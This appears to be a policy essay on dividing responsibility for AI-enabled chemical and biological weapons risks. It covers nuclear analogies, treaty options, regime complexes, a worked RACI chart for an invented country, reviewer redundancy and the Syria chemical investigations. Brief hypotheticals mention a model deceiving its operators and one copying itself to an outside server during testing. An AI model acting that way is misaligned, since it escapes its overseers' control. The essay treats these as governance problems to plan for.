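Inspectors cannot account for trained models by weight, as they can for plutonium. A model is code that people can copy endlessly at no cost, as a writer in Lawfare points out, so finding one copy does not tell an inspector how many others exist. Copying a model also leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft as it could with missing plutonium.

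Many researchers therefore propose counting chips instead. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and large training runs need many of them. Baker, in a study of nuclear verification described by Hatz, concluded that checking AI treaties might be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed, if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods in time. Sastry and colleagues, who developed the case for controlling computing power, are more cautious. They note that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, and that nothing in the nuclear field resembles the release of a trained model's weights. Counting chips might reveal that a company had trained a large model, but it would not show whether the model could help someone poison people.

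Governments also built the first nuclear weapons themselves, whereas private companies build the leading AI models. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, write that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules. The contrast is only partial, because private companies run many nuclear power stations under government licence, and governments can act against AI companies too. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that US government action in June 2026 took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days. More importantly, the IAEA deals with governments that already license every reactor, while most governments have no comparable licence for AI models. Roberts and colleagues add that large technology companies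 would have strong commercial reasons to influence an AI agency, so the industry might capture it more easily than it could capture the IAEA.

Speed is a further problem. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but gained substantial powers only after governments concluded the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, whereas AI developers replace their leading models within months. Even a mature inspectorate can be slow to detect secret work. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before the IAEA's inspectors confirmed it.

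Hatz accepts most of these differences but still thinks the comparison is useful. Scholars also use nuclear history to describe rivalry between states more precisely, to learn which policies failed, and to show that statesmen once took very ambitious plans seriously. These are fair reasons to study the IAEA, but they do not justify copying it.

### Who would have to sign

The best-known failure is the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946. It would have given an international body control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one study in Hatz's review, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The NPT succeeded two decades later because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained by keeping the bomb from anyone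 else.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects a similar obstacle today. Salib argues that China will not accept an agreement that fixes it in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten China's trade to obtain a mutual one. The United States might refuse as well. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, described the Trump administration as "aggressively dismissing global governance for AI". Either country could block a meaningful agency by not joining, since inspectors would then have few leading models to inspect. The UN General Assembly can create a new body by majority vote, as it did with the scientific panel, but it cannot send inspectors into a country that objects.

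Governments would also have to decide who runs the agency. The IAEA's board has 35 members, with 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology and 22 for members elected to two-year terms. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI body could likewise give the leading AI powers permanent seats or extra votes. This might persuade the United States and China to join, but other countries would have less say over a technology that also endangers them. Punishing violations would be even harder if the agency had to rely on the Security Council, where Russia has protected Syria from penalties over its chemical weapons.

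Two law professors, Martin and Kelly (2026), argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. This claim depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. Suppose each gives racing ahead alone a score of 4 (best), mutual restraint 3, a race between both countries 2, and holding back alone 1 (worst). Each government then does better by racing, whatever the other does, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

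But a government that fears advanced AI might prefer mutual restraint (4) to racing ahead alone (3). Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and racing 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is worth more whenever *p* is above one half. Other scores would move that threshold, but the government would still need some confidence that its rival would hold back.

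Inspections can supply that confidence. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for an American defence think tank, believe that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat while the United States complies. An American official who believed this would put *p* close to zero, and would race even while preferring mutual restraint. Only inspections good enough to catch cheating would change that official's mind, and nobody has yet shown that such inspections work for AI.

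Experts also disagree about what kind of agreement to seek. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared limits on who may have advanced AI, a system of verification, and an international monopoly, and concluded that it was too soon to say which was most feasible. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) includes the argument that traditional arms control is unsuitable for AI with human-level abilities. One alternative it presents is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

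### Giving existing bodies more to do

A wider mandate would spare governments from building a new institution. The OPCW, for example, already has chemists, laboratories and nearly every state as a member. Its members could ask it to judge whether AI models give dangerous help with chemistry, or to keep a secure collection of test questions for national institutes.

The most thorough method is to amend the treaty. An amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention fails if any member votes against it, and it takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. Amendments to the Biological Weapons Convention bind only the states that accept them, so a country with a leading AI developer could opt out. Members can also agree on a new reading of the existing text, as the OPCW's Executive Council did for terrorism in 2001. Such a decision can give the staff new tasks, but national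 legislatures would still have to impose any duties on AI companies.

Export-control groups have simpler procedures but are more vulnerable to vetoes. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides everything by consensus and has no way to expel a member. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists since its invasion of Ukraine, and that other members have adopted their own controls outside the group. Adding AI models to the lists would require Russia's agreement.

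A lack of money would limit a wider mandate even if nobody vetoed it. A brief from the Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, says the Biological Weapons Convention is so short of resources that it struggles to do its present job, "much less to expand" it. Any new task for its four staff members would be unfunded. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from the American defence research institute INSS, describes treaties written for state programmes that grew pathogens in secure facilities, while universities, start-ups and contract laboratories can now do advanced biological work. INSS considers the treaties mismatched rather than obsolete. Political conditions may allow some change. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) thought that President Trump's 2025 address to the General Assembly could help, provided that the Convention's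 members changed their approach.

A wider mandate would suit chemical risks well, because the OPCW could compare a model's advice with what its chemists know about making and handling toxic substances. It would work less well for a general-purpose model that might also help with pathogens and nuclear engineering, because three bodies might test the model separately, each for its own kind of weapon. None would be responsible for a model that deceived its operators. The OPCW would also have to hire people who know how to draw out a model's abilities, and AISI and the companies already compete for them.

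### Regime complexes and orchestration

Formal links build on existing institutions. In 2004, Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" for a set of partly overlapping institutions on one subject, with none in charge of the rest, and political scientists have since studied how such institutions interact. Raustiala and Victor's example was plant genetic resources, such as the seeds of useful crops. A UN food agency had treated them as a common heritage, a later biodiversity treaty gave each state rights over its own, and world trade rules required governments to protect new plant varieties. A government that disliked the rule in one forum could press for a different one in another.

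Robert Keohane and Victor applied the idea to climate change in 2011. They described a scale running from one comprehensive regime to a scatter of unconnected institutions. They argued that loosely linked institutions, in the middle of the scale, could adapt faster than a single treaty and fit different problems better. They judged such arrangements by standards that included coherence, accountability and fairness, and did not assume that every one works.

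Roberts and colleagues call today's arrangements for AI a weak regime complex, because the institutions mostly work separately. They would first strengthen it by aligning the institutions' aims, sharing more information, building partnerships and creating ways to settle conflicts between institutions, and then create new institutions to fill any remaining gaps. They give two main reasons. First, AI is a set of loosely connected problems, so a single agency would need unprecedented powers and its mandate would soon be out of date. Second, governments that quarrel in one forum can still cooperate in another.

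Roberts and colleagues use climate policy as their precedent. After the Copenhagen conference of 2009 failed to produce a meaningful global agreement, governments relied less on a single central agreement and encouraged cities, regions and companies to act as well. Scientific reports from the UN's climate panel gave all of them a common basis. Roberts and colleagues therefore made an authoritative expert body their first priority for AI. They suggested the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as a stopgap, with a mandate from the G20 group of large economies. The UN's scientific panel on AI has since taken on part of this role, although the General Assembly excluded military matters from its mandate.

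The climate precedent is weaker for weapons than for most uses of AI. A city that cuts its carbon emissions helps a little even if its neighbour does nothing, but one developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can undo the precautions of all the others.

In 2015 Kenneth Abbott and co-authors described "orchestration", a method that institutions with few powers can use. The institution enlists a willing intermediary and supports it with money, information or public approval, and the intermediary influences the people whose behaviour the institution wants to change, without either giving orders. The UN Environment Programme, for example, helped an outside initiative develop standards that companies use to report on their environmental effects. The OPCW could similarly lend chemists and test questions to AISI, which would use them to test models that developers share. The OPCW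 would then influence companies over which it has no authority, but only as long as AISI and the developers were willing.

Links between existing bodies vary in strength. The weakest is a promise to share information, under which AISI would tell defence chemists what it has found. Under a duty to consult, AISI could not complete a chemical evaluation until those chemists had judged the model's answers. A duty to respond would require an office with legal powers to decide within a set time whether to use them, and to give its reasons. This last duty gives the office no new subject or powers, though lawyers might still call it a wider mandate.

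Linking existing bodies requires fewer people to agree than a treaty does. A minister can often connect two national institutions by administrative decision, and a legislature can make the connection binding. Links between international bodies need wider agreement. The OPCW's member states, for example, must approve its agreements with other organisations. Security services may still refuse to share weapons knowledge with people who lack clearance, and companies may refuse to let AISI pass on their secrets.

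### Choosing the weakest forum

Critics of regime complexes warn that governments and companies will seek out whichever institution has the weakest requirements, a practice known as forum shopping. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that this already happens with technical standards, because four international organisations write standards for AI and companies can choose among them. They also admit that participants in a loose arrangement can shirk their responsibilities or break their promises, as some governments and companies have done with climate pledges.

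Each additional forum makes it easier to look cooperative while preventing a decision. A developer that expected a poor result from AISI's chemists could take its model to a less demanding institute in the international network and advertise the better score. A government could insist that weapons risks belong in the UN's Global Dialogue, which cannot make decisions, and then tell the OPCW that the UN was already dealing with them.

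Links can reduce forum shopping if the institutions agree on a minimum set of tests and refuse to recognise results from anyone who skips them. The network's July 2026 guidance might become the basis for such a rule, although no member currently has to follow it. A single agency would not end forum shopping either, because a state could stay outside it.

### Lewis's case against an agreement

Calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons grew in August 2026, after US researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, called these demands disconnected from reality and set out what an agreement would need.

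One requirement is a shared sense of threat. Lewis points out that the Cuban Missile Crisis led to a generation of arms agreements because American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War and feared a nuclear war. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. The Biological Weapons Convention is a partial counterexample. No biological catastrophe prompted President Nixon to renounce American biological weapons in 1969, and the treaty opened for signature three years later. But the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme, which suggests that a treaty without a shared fear may have little effect.

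Lewis also requires all the main parties to agree that they must deal with the risk. He considers Russia's thinking unclear, and believes that China worries about AI as a weapon but expects to manage the danger without pausing development. His account is open to challenge, since Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping restarted talks between the two governments on reducing AI risks. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reports that AI was also on the agenda for Xi's visit to the White House in September. Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, searched systematically for subjects on which dialogue could be productive, and Chinese and Western scholars published a joint study, *US-China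 Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. This evidence shows that the two sides will talk, but not that they will agree to limits.

Lewis argues that every extra party makes agreement harder. He would not start at the UN or let companies negotiate as the equals of states. Roberts and colleagues partly agree, because they think an agreement between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to control the main risks. But excluding companies from the negotiations has a drawback, because they hold the models and most of the evidence about them.

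Finally, national leaders must want the agreement themselves. Lewis says that an agreement without China would have limited value, but that China might negotiate mainly to slow down the United States. He recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

Lewis adds that biological controls are especially hard to design. Negotiators once considered restricting breweries, because their equipment can also produce biological weapons. He cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998 as an example of mistaken evidence about such weapons, although the US government had linked the plant to a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon. His claim that only attacks on a salad bar and a subway car have ever involved biological weapons is less convincing, because letters containing anthrax killed five people in the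 United States in 2001.

### What links can do without a treaty

Lewis's objection applies most directly to a new agency. He would ask how to supplement existing agreements, such as the biological weapons treaty. Links between bodies within one country need even less international agreement. Britain can connect AISI to its own defence chemists, and the United States can connect CAISI to its weapons laboratories, without asking China or Russia, so each government can act on its own view of the threat. Because a few countries are home to most of the leading developers, links inside those countries would cover many of the strongest models.

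Informal arrangements between rivals can sometimes help too. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) found many cases in which states limited weapons through non-binding agreements or unwritten restraint. Rivals can probably cooperate most easily on subjects that reveal the least sensitive information. A study in Hatz's review found that American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety needed more trust as the technology became more complex, because each side risked exposing such information. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) proposed that the September talks aim for agreement on what counts as an urgent safety concern. Reaching that agreement would require less trust than opening a laboratory to the other side.

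Links between existing bodies would also give governments a starting point if a crisis changed their minds. Between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the atomic bomb made leaders consider plans they would normally have called naive, and then the opportunity passed. Officials who had already tested models together would at least know what they wanted to inspect.

This answer to Lewis has serious weaknesses. Lamberth and Scharre also write that arms control is the exception when nations compete, so their successful cases do not show what usually happens. Neither the British and American links nor the network of AI institutes would reach a Chinese developer. If that developer published the weights of a dangerous model, AISI's work with its chemists would not keep the model out of Britain. A link also would not stop a government from ignoring its own experts for fear of losing the race.

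Linking existing bodies also cannot create a power that no institution has. If AISI and the defence chemists agreed that the unreleased model was dangerous, the British government would be better warned than it is now, but only Parliament could give somebody the authority to stop the release.

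## How to assign responsibilities

Deciding on release is one of nine tasks in controlling a dangerous ability in an AI model. If Parliament gave somebody the authority to stop a dangerous release, that person would still need a threshold, a test result to compare with it and a plan in case the decision was wrong.

Long before any release, scientists have to watch for advances, in AI and in the laboratory, that change what an attacker could do. Somebody has to set capability thresholds, test each new model against them and decide whether the developer may release it. An office has to receive reports of dangerous results and accidents. If something goes wrong, one team has to limit the harm, and another has to investigate what happened. Somebody then has to decide which person, company or state is to blame and impose penalties.

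These tasks need different strengths. Testing requires access to the model and people who can draw out its abilities. Deciding whether a company may release a model requires legal power over the company, but not a laboratory. An emergency team can act on a good guess. Whoever attributes blame has to convince a court or other governments, and should have no stake in the finding.

### Why divide the work by task

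Governments could instead divide the work by technology, giving chemistry to one office, pathogens to another and AI to a third. American food safety shows the problems with this approach. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes a system involving 15 federal agencies. The Food and Drug Administration sets standards for nearly all food, but the Department of Agriculture does essentially the same job for meat, poultry and processed egg products. In 2008 congressional auditors found that oversight was inconsistent and coordination ineffective. The United States also divided financial regulation among five federal agencies according to the type of business. Critics complained that these agencies duplicated one another's work while some financial companies that were not banks escaped regulation.

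AI models fit such a division even less well, because one model can help with several kinds of weapon. If one institution is in charge of testing, it can consult chemists or virologists, depending on the subject. When a new technology appears, the testers consult different experts, and everyone else's job stays the same.

When responsibilities are divided by task, information can get lost whenever one institution hands work to another. Governments can reduce this loss by keeping specialists together and lending them to whichever body needs them. Some separations are useful, though. Freeman and Rossi note that one American agency writes and enforces workplace safety standards, while a separate commission hears employers' challenges, so the enforcer does not judge its own case.

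### The RACI chart

A RACI chart is a table with a row for each task and a column for each participant. Each cell contains one or more of four letters. R (responsible) marks whoever does the work, and A (accountable) marks whoever has the final say and answers for the result. C (consulted) marks whoever the others must consult, and I (informed) marks whoever they must keep informed. When the participants are institutions, the accountable one is the lead body.

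In a chart for public institutions, every task should have exactly one accountable body, and that body should have the legal power, information and money to act. Without all three, a body is accountable only on paper. A task that meets both conditions has no jurisdictional gap. If two bodies are accountable, each can expect the other to act, and afterwards each can blame the other. The political scientist Herman Finer made a broader argument of this kind in 1941. According to *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, Finer considered clear lines of command the basis of ministers' responsibility in a democracy.

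The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a temporary group of scientific advisers, includes a chart like this in Annex 6 for the organisation's own use of AI. One proposed use is software to help staff process member states' declarations. The chart covers 33 activities, from choosing uses for AI to dealing with incidents. Its five columns are all staff roles: subject experts who understand AI, data scientists, data engineers, software engineers and knowledge managers.

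Each of the 33 activities has exactly one A, so the chart passes the first half of the test. Three activities have no R: choosing a model's design, deploying the system and testing it. These gaps matter little inside one organisation. If nobody tests the software, a manager can find the money and tell somebody to do it. Staff who disagree can take the dispute to the same Director-General.

Separate institutions usually have no such manager. AISI cannot give orders to a defence laboratory or spend its budget. Marking an institution as accountable (A) therefore achieves nothing until a law or a minister gives it the necessary power. If no institution is marked as responsible (R), the work may never happen.

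Responsibilities should also be divided more strictly between institutions than between colleagues. In the OPCW chart, software engineers are accountable for deploying a system, testing it and monitoring its performance, which is reasonable in an office where others can check on the engineers. But if one public body approved AI models, tested them and investigated their failures, nobody outside it would be well placed to notice its mistakes.

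### A worked example

Consider an invented country with an AI institute, a biodefence laboratory inside the defence ministry, a health agency that handles outbreaks and an AI regulator that can demand documents from companies. A developer tests a new model and finds that it has crossed a biological capability threshold, because it could significantly help someone with basic training obtain a dangerous pathogen. The developer has not yet released the model. An official drafts this plan:

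| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Why it fails the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | AI institute | AI institute | It lacks information: the developer may refuse access, and the laboratory may not share what it knows about pathogens |
| Deciding on release | Developer | AI institute and health agency | Two bodies are accountable, and neither can stop a release |
| Receiving reports | Biodefence laboratory | Biodefence laboratory | It has no money to staff the office at night or at weekends |
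| Anything else | Nobody | Nobody | No body is accountable |

The draft could fail even though competent people appear in almost every row. If the developer sent its result to the laboratory on a Friday evening, nobody would read it until Monday. The AI institute would ask for access and might get only a limited version of the model. Even if the institute and the health agency both wrote letters expressing concern, the developer could still release the model on schedule.

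To repair the plan, the government has to do more than reassign responsibilities. The legislature has to ban the release of any model that reaches the threshold until the regulator approves it, and require developers to give the AI institute full access. The defence ministry has to let some of the institute's staff see secret findings, and the finance ministry has to fund a desk at the regulator that is open day and night. The government can then adopt the full table below, in which day 0 is the day the developer's test shows that the model has reached the threshold.

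| Task | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the science | AI institute | AI institute and biodefence laboratory | Universities and developers | Regulator | Report every six months |
| Setting the threshold | Regulator | AI institute, which writes the draft | Biodefence laboratory, health agency and developers | The public, except for secret details | Review every year |
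| Receiving reports | Regulator | Regulator's duty desk | Nobody | AI institute, biodefence laboratory and health agency | Developer reports by day 1; the desk passes the report on by day 2 |
| Testing the model | AI institute | AI institute and biodefence laboratory, working separately | Developer | Regulator | Day 21 |
| Deciding on release | Regulator | Regulator | AI institute, biodefence laboratory and developer | Health agency and cabinet office | Day 30 |
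| Responding to an incident | Health agency | Health agency, police and developer | AI institute and biodefence laboratory | Cabinet office and affected foreign governments | Start within one hour of a report |
| Investigating | Independent investigator | Investigator's staff | All the bodies above | Parliament | First findings within 60 days |
| Attributing blame | Public prosecutor | Prosecutor and police | Investigator | Cabinet office | Decision on charges within 30 days of the final findings |
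| Imposing penalties | Court | Court | Prosecution and defence | The public | Ordinary legal time limits |

The law in this country also lets the health agency order a developer to suspend access to a model for 72 hours, so the agency doesn't have to wait for the regulator in an emergency. The investigator is independent because the regulator's approval might be one of the things that went wrong. If the evidence pointed to a foreign government, the table would need another row, since a prosecutor cannot charge a state. The cabinet would probably have to be accountable for accusing that government.

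Suppose that on day 21 the AI institute reports that the model is below the threshold after all, while the laboratory reports that it is above. Under the country's tie-breaking rule, the stricter finding stands unless the regulator gives written reasons for preferring the other. On day 30 the regulator might allow only vetted research laboratories to use the model. If it fails to decide by then, the model stays unreleased and a minister must decide within ten days. Missing a deadline therefore never permits a release, but officials cannot block a product indefinitely by doing nothing.

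If institutions disagree about which of them should lead, the cabinet office chooses within 48 hours, and the body in the table leads until then. Freeman and Rossi argue that agencies in serious conflict need "a designated ultimate arbiter" to make policy together. In 2010 the US Congress created one for financial regulation, a council that can resolve disputes when the agencies cannot.

Some risks will fit none of the nine rows. For example, the model might copy itself to an outside server during testing, before the developer has released it and with no pathogen or patients involved. This country's residual rule makes the regulator the lead body for any AI risk that no row covers, and the cabinet office has three days to confirm that choice or name another body. Any official who notices such a risk must tell the regulator's duty desk the same day.

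The residual rule has to meet the same test as the rest of the table. The regulator needs emergency powers to make the developer shut down a system and preserve its records. It also needs a reserve fund to pay for the work. Because officials could misuse such broad powers, the legislature might limit each order to 72 hours unless a judge extends it.

The table still depends on the developer to run the first test and report the result honestly. If a developer never tests its model, the deadlines that run from day 0 never start, so the AI institute would also need the right to test models without an invitation. A foreign developer could publish a model's weights without asking this regulator. The deadlines also limit what evidence a team can collect. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight weeks, so a team with 21 days would have to rely mostly on written tests and expert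 judgement.

### Ways to bind agencies to the table

Governments often share one job among several agencies. According to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, American laws give powers to almost three executive agencies on average, and most joint policymaking by agencies is voluntary. Merging agencies may not help. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress combined scores of agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, but Freeman and Rossi found that disputes over who handled drug trafficking continued. Freeman and Rossi also compare several ways to make separate agencies work together.

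The gentlest option is a duty to consult, which varies greatly in strength. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies before it registers a pesticide, though it could probably do so without this provision. When it writes pesticide regulations, it must ask the Departments of Agriculture and Health for their opinions. If they reply in writing within 30 days, it must publish their comments with its own response. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has a stricter duty when it licenses hydropower. It must follow other agencies' recommendations unless it publishes findings that doing so would conflict with its legal duties.

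Advice can be hard for an agency to ignore even when it isn't legally binding. American agencies must consult the federal wildlife services about projects that might endanger protected species. An agency that disregards their opinion risks penalties and defeat in court, and the Supreme Court has said such opinions have a "powerful coercive effect".

The hydropower rule is the closest model for the tie-breaking rule in the example. The laboratory's finding would normally prevail, but the regulator could depart from it and would have to explain why. The regulator might have to file some of its reasons in secret, which would make them harder for the public to judge.

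Requiring consent is stronger. For example, the US Secretary of the Interior cannot issue regulations on coal-mining waste without the EPA's agreement. If the regulator in the example needed the laboratory's consent, a careless regulator could not release a dangerous model on its own. But the laboratory could then block any release without answering for the consequences, and nobody could make it decide. If the law gave both bodies the final say, the table would fail its test again.

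The most common tool is probably the memorandum of understanding, a written agreement in which agencies divide tasks or promise to share information. In a 1954 memorandum, the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that normally only one of them would act against a company over prescription drug advertising. Agencies can write such agreements quickly and adapt them to their needs, but courts generally cannot enforce them.

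Naming a lead body is not enough to make agencies coordinate, as a 2006 memorandum on permits for power lines on federal land shows. Congress had told the Department of Energy in 2005 to coordinate the permits, and the next year the department and eight other agencies signed the memorandum, which made the department the lead. Companies still had to go from one agency to the next. After months of negotiation, the agencies signed a new memorandum in 2009, this time with a White House office involved. It made the departments that managed federal land the leads there and FERC the lead elsewhere, set deadlines and required a single shared record. Freeman and Rossi thought this would reduce duplication, but they wrote little more than two years after it was signed.

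Agencies can also issue a joint regulation, which binds companies and which courts can enforce. When the EPA and the American road safety agency wrote joint standards for new cars in 2009 and 2010, their staff often met daily, pooled data and examined each other's methods, though each agency kept its own computer model. An AI regulator and a health agency could set a biological threshold in the same way. But the method takes a lot of staff time, and only 3.9 per cent of American federal regulations in 2010 were joint. It might be too slow for a threshold that needs yearly review.

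A president or prime minister can often act faster than a legislature. American presidents can send executive agencies written instructions with deadlines, or put a White House office in charge. They have less control over independent agencies and need Congress for any large reorganisation. A new president may also have little interest in a predecessor's instructions. In the example, the cabinet office is well placed to settle disputes and apply the residual rule, because both require quick decisions. The power to stop a release should come from a statute, and a memorandum can settle details such as how the AI institute stores the laboratory's secrets.

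### Is overlap wasteful?

In the worked example, the AI institute and the biodefence laboratory both test the same model, which a finance ministry might see as paying twice for one job. Martin Landau, an American political scientist, defended duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He began with an airliner that landed safely despite a rudder problem because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. He attributed the reliability of airliners to redundancy, meaning spare parts and alternative ways to do the same thing.

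Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military purchasing, quotes Landau's main argument. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that enough redundancy can make a system more reliable than any of its parts. Without redundancy, a process with 100 steps that each work 99 per cent of the time works only about 37 per cent of the time. The worked example has five tasks up to the release decision. If each went right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would go right only 77 per cent of the time.

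Duplication also helps people discover mistakes. *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (Acquisition Talk, 2021) quotes Landau as writing that "error could not be detected" in an organisation with as few parts as possible. A laboratory that wrongly clears a model may never find out. If a second laboratory tests the same model and gets a different result, the regulator at least knows that one of them is wrong.

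The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how the reviewers behave. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous models, and their mistakes are unrelated. The second would miss a tenth of the models that the first missed, so 1 per cent would get past both. The website Farnam Street quotes the same calculation for car brakes from Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems*, a book on redundancy in government. If each of two independent brake circuits fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred.

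| Situation | Each reviewer misses | Dangerous models that get through with two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful and their mistakes are unrelated | 10% | 1% |
| Each relaxes because the other is there | 40% | 16% |
| Neither can see the danger in 8% of dangerous models | 10% | About 8% |
| Both are careful, but both must object to stop a release | 10% | 19% |

If both reviewers relax and each misses 40 per cent of dangerous models, 16 per cent get through, compared with 10 per cent for one careful reviewer. Two reviewers do better than the careful one if each misses less than about 32 per cent, because 0.32 times 0.32 is roughly 0.10.

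Adding reviewers does not overcome blind spots that they all share. Let *c* be the share of dangerous models in which no reviewer can see the danger, and *q* the share of the remaining models that each reviewer independently misses. With *n* reviewers, the share that all of them miss is *c* + (1 − *c*)*qⁿ*. If *c* is 8 per cent and one reviewer misses 10 per cent in total, a second reviewer reduces the misses only to 8.04 per cent, and no number of reviewers can bring them below 8 per cent. A NASA paper called *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states the same limit for machines.

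The last row of the table shows the effect of the decision rule. If either reviewer can stop a release, a dangerous model gets through only when both miss the danger, whereas if both must object, it gets through when either misses it. The stricter finding therefore prevails in the worked example. This rule also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5 per cent of harmless models, and their errors are unrelated, at least one will object to almost 10 per cent.

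Reviewers may be less careful when they know others are checking the same thing. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models agencies that choose how hard to work, whereas earlier studies treated their actions as fixed. After the attacks of September 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less safe. One fault, such as a guard who secretly helps the attackers, might defeat the whole force. Guards might also leave the work to one another, or feel so well protected that they take more risks. Developers, too, could take more risks, by preparing a release less carefully because two public laboratories will check it.

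In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards succeed or fail independently, two are about 84 per cent effective together, five are only about 56 per cent effective, and six are completely ineffective. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this result depends on the assumptions. If each new guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, five guards are about 92 per cent effective together, and adding more slowly reduces the total. If the reduction is only 5 per cent, total effectiveness rises to almost 100 per cent.

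Adding guards might even make each one work better. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might give them a reason to stay and fight. It could also put two people on the most sensitive jobs, so one traitor could do less damage. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three concerns, including the one about shared faults. But a simulation cannot show how strong these effects are among real guards, let alone among people who test AI models.

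Two laboratories that ask the same questions may share the same blind spots. A government can make this less likely by choosing reviewers who work differently. Blanken and Lepore, in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, distinguish true redundancy from "portfolio diversification", and the worked example needs some of the latter. The AI institute might measure how much a model improves novices' plans, while the laboratory's virologists look for mistakes in the model's advice. Neither should see the other's result before submitting its own.

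Even when tests overlap, each responsibility can belong to a single body. The AI institute is responsible for ensuring that both tests are finished by day 21, and the regulator alone is responsible for the release decision. Landau might object that this leaves no backup for the regulator. The minister can step in if the regulator fails to decide, but nobody checks an approval before the model is released. The government could require a second signature for the most dangerous models, but this would add delay and make it less clear who is responsible for the decision.

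Bunn suggested testing guards' performance with exercises. American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks in which both sides carry equipment similar to laser tag. A government could test its AI reviewers by giving them models in which researchers had hidden a known dangerous ability. If two reviewers each missed the ability in 10 per cent of the models, and both missed it in the same 1 per cent, their mistakes would appear unrelated. If both missed it in the same 6 per cent, they would probably share a weakness. Bunn wanted outsiders to design the exercises because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that their own shirking could be a problem.

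## What earlier divisions of responsibility achieved

No government has yet used a plan like the one in the worked example, but institutions have shared responsibility for other dual-use technologies for decades. Examples include the investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, American rules for biotechnology, an international plan for radiation emergencies and the Security Council's attempt to keep weapons from non-state actors.

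### Chemical attacks in Syria

On 19 March 2013 the Syrian government told the United Nations that armed groups had fired a chemical rocket at Khan Al Asal, near Aleppo, killing 25 people. It asked for an investigation the next day, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon set one up the day after that. France and Britain asked Ban to investigate other alleged attacks.

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW had no right to inspect there. But when an alleged attack involves a state outside the treaty, *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, part of the treaty's verification annex, requires the OPCW to put its resources at the Secretary-General's disposal if asked. Officials had worked out the details in advance. According to the mission's final report, published as the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General*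 (2013), the UN and the OPCW had signed an arrangement for such investigations in September 2012. The UN had signed one with the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2011. Ban could therefore ask the OPCW for a team of experts and WHO for help with the medical evidence, and put the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström in charge of both.

Getting into Syria took much longer. An advance team waited in Cyprus from 7 April to 12 May while the UN and the Syrian government negotiated over access. The inspectors were in Damascus on 21 August, when a far larger attack hit the suburb of Ghouta. Of 16 alleged attacks, the mission had enough credible information to investigate seven, and it concluded that chemical weapons had been used in five.

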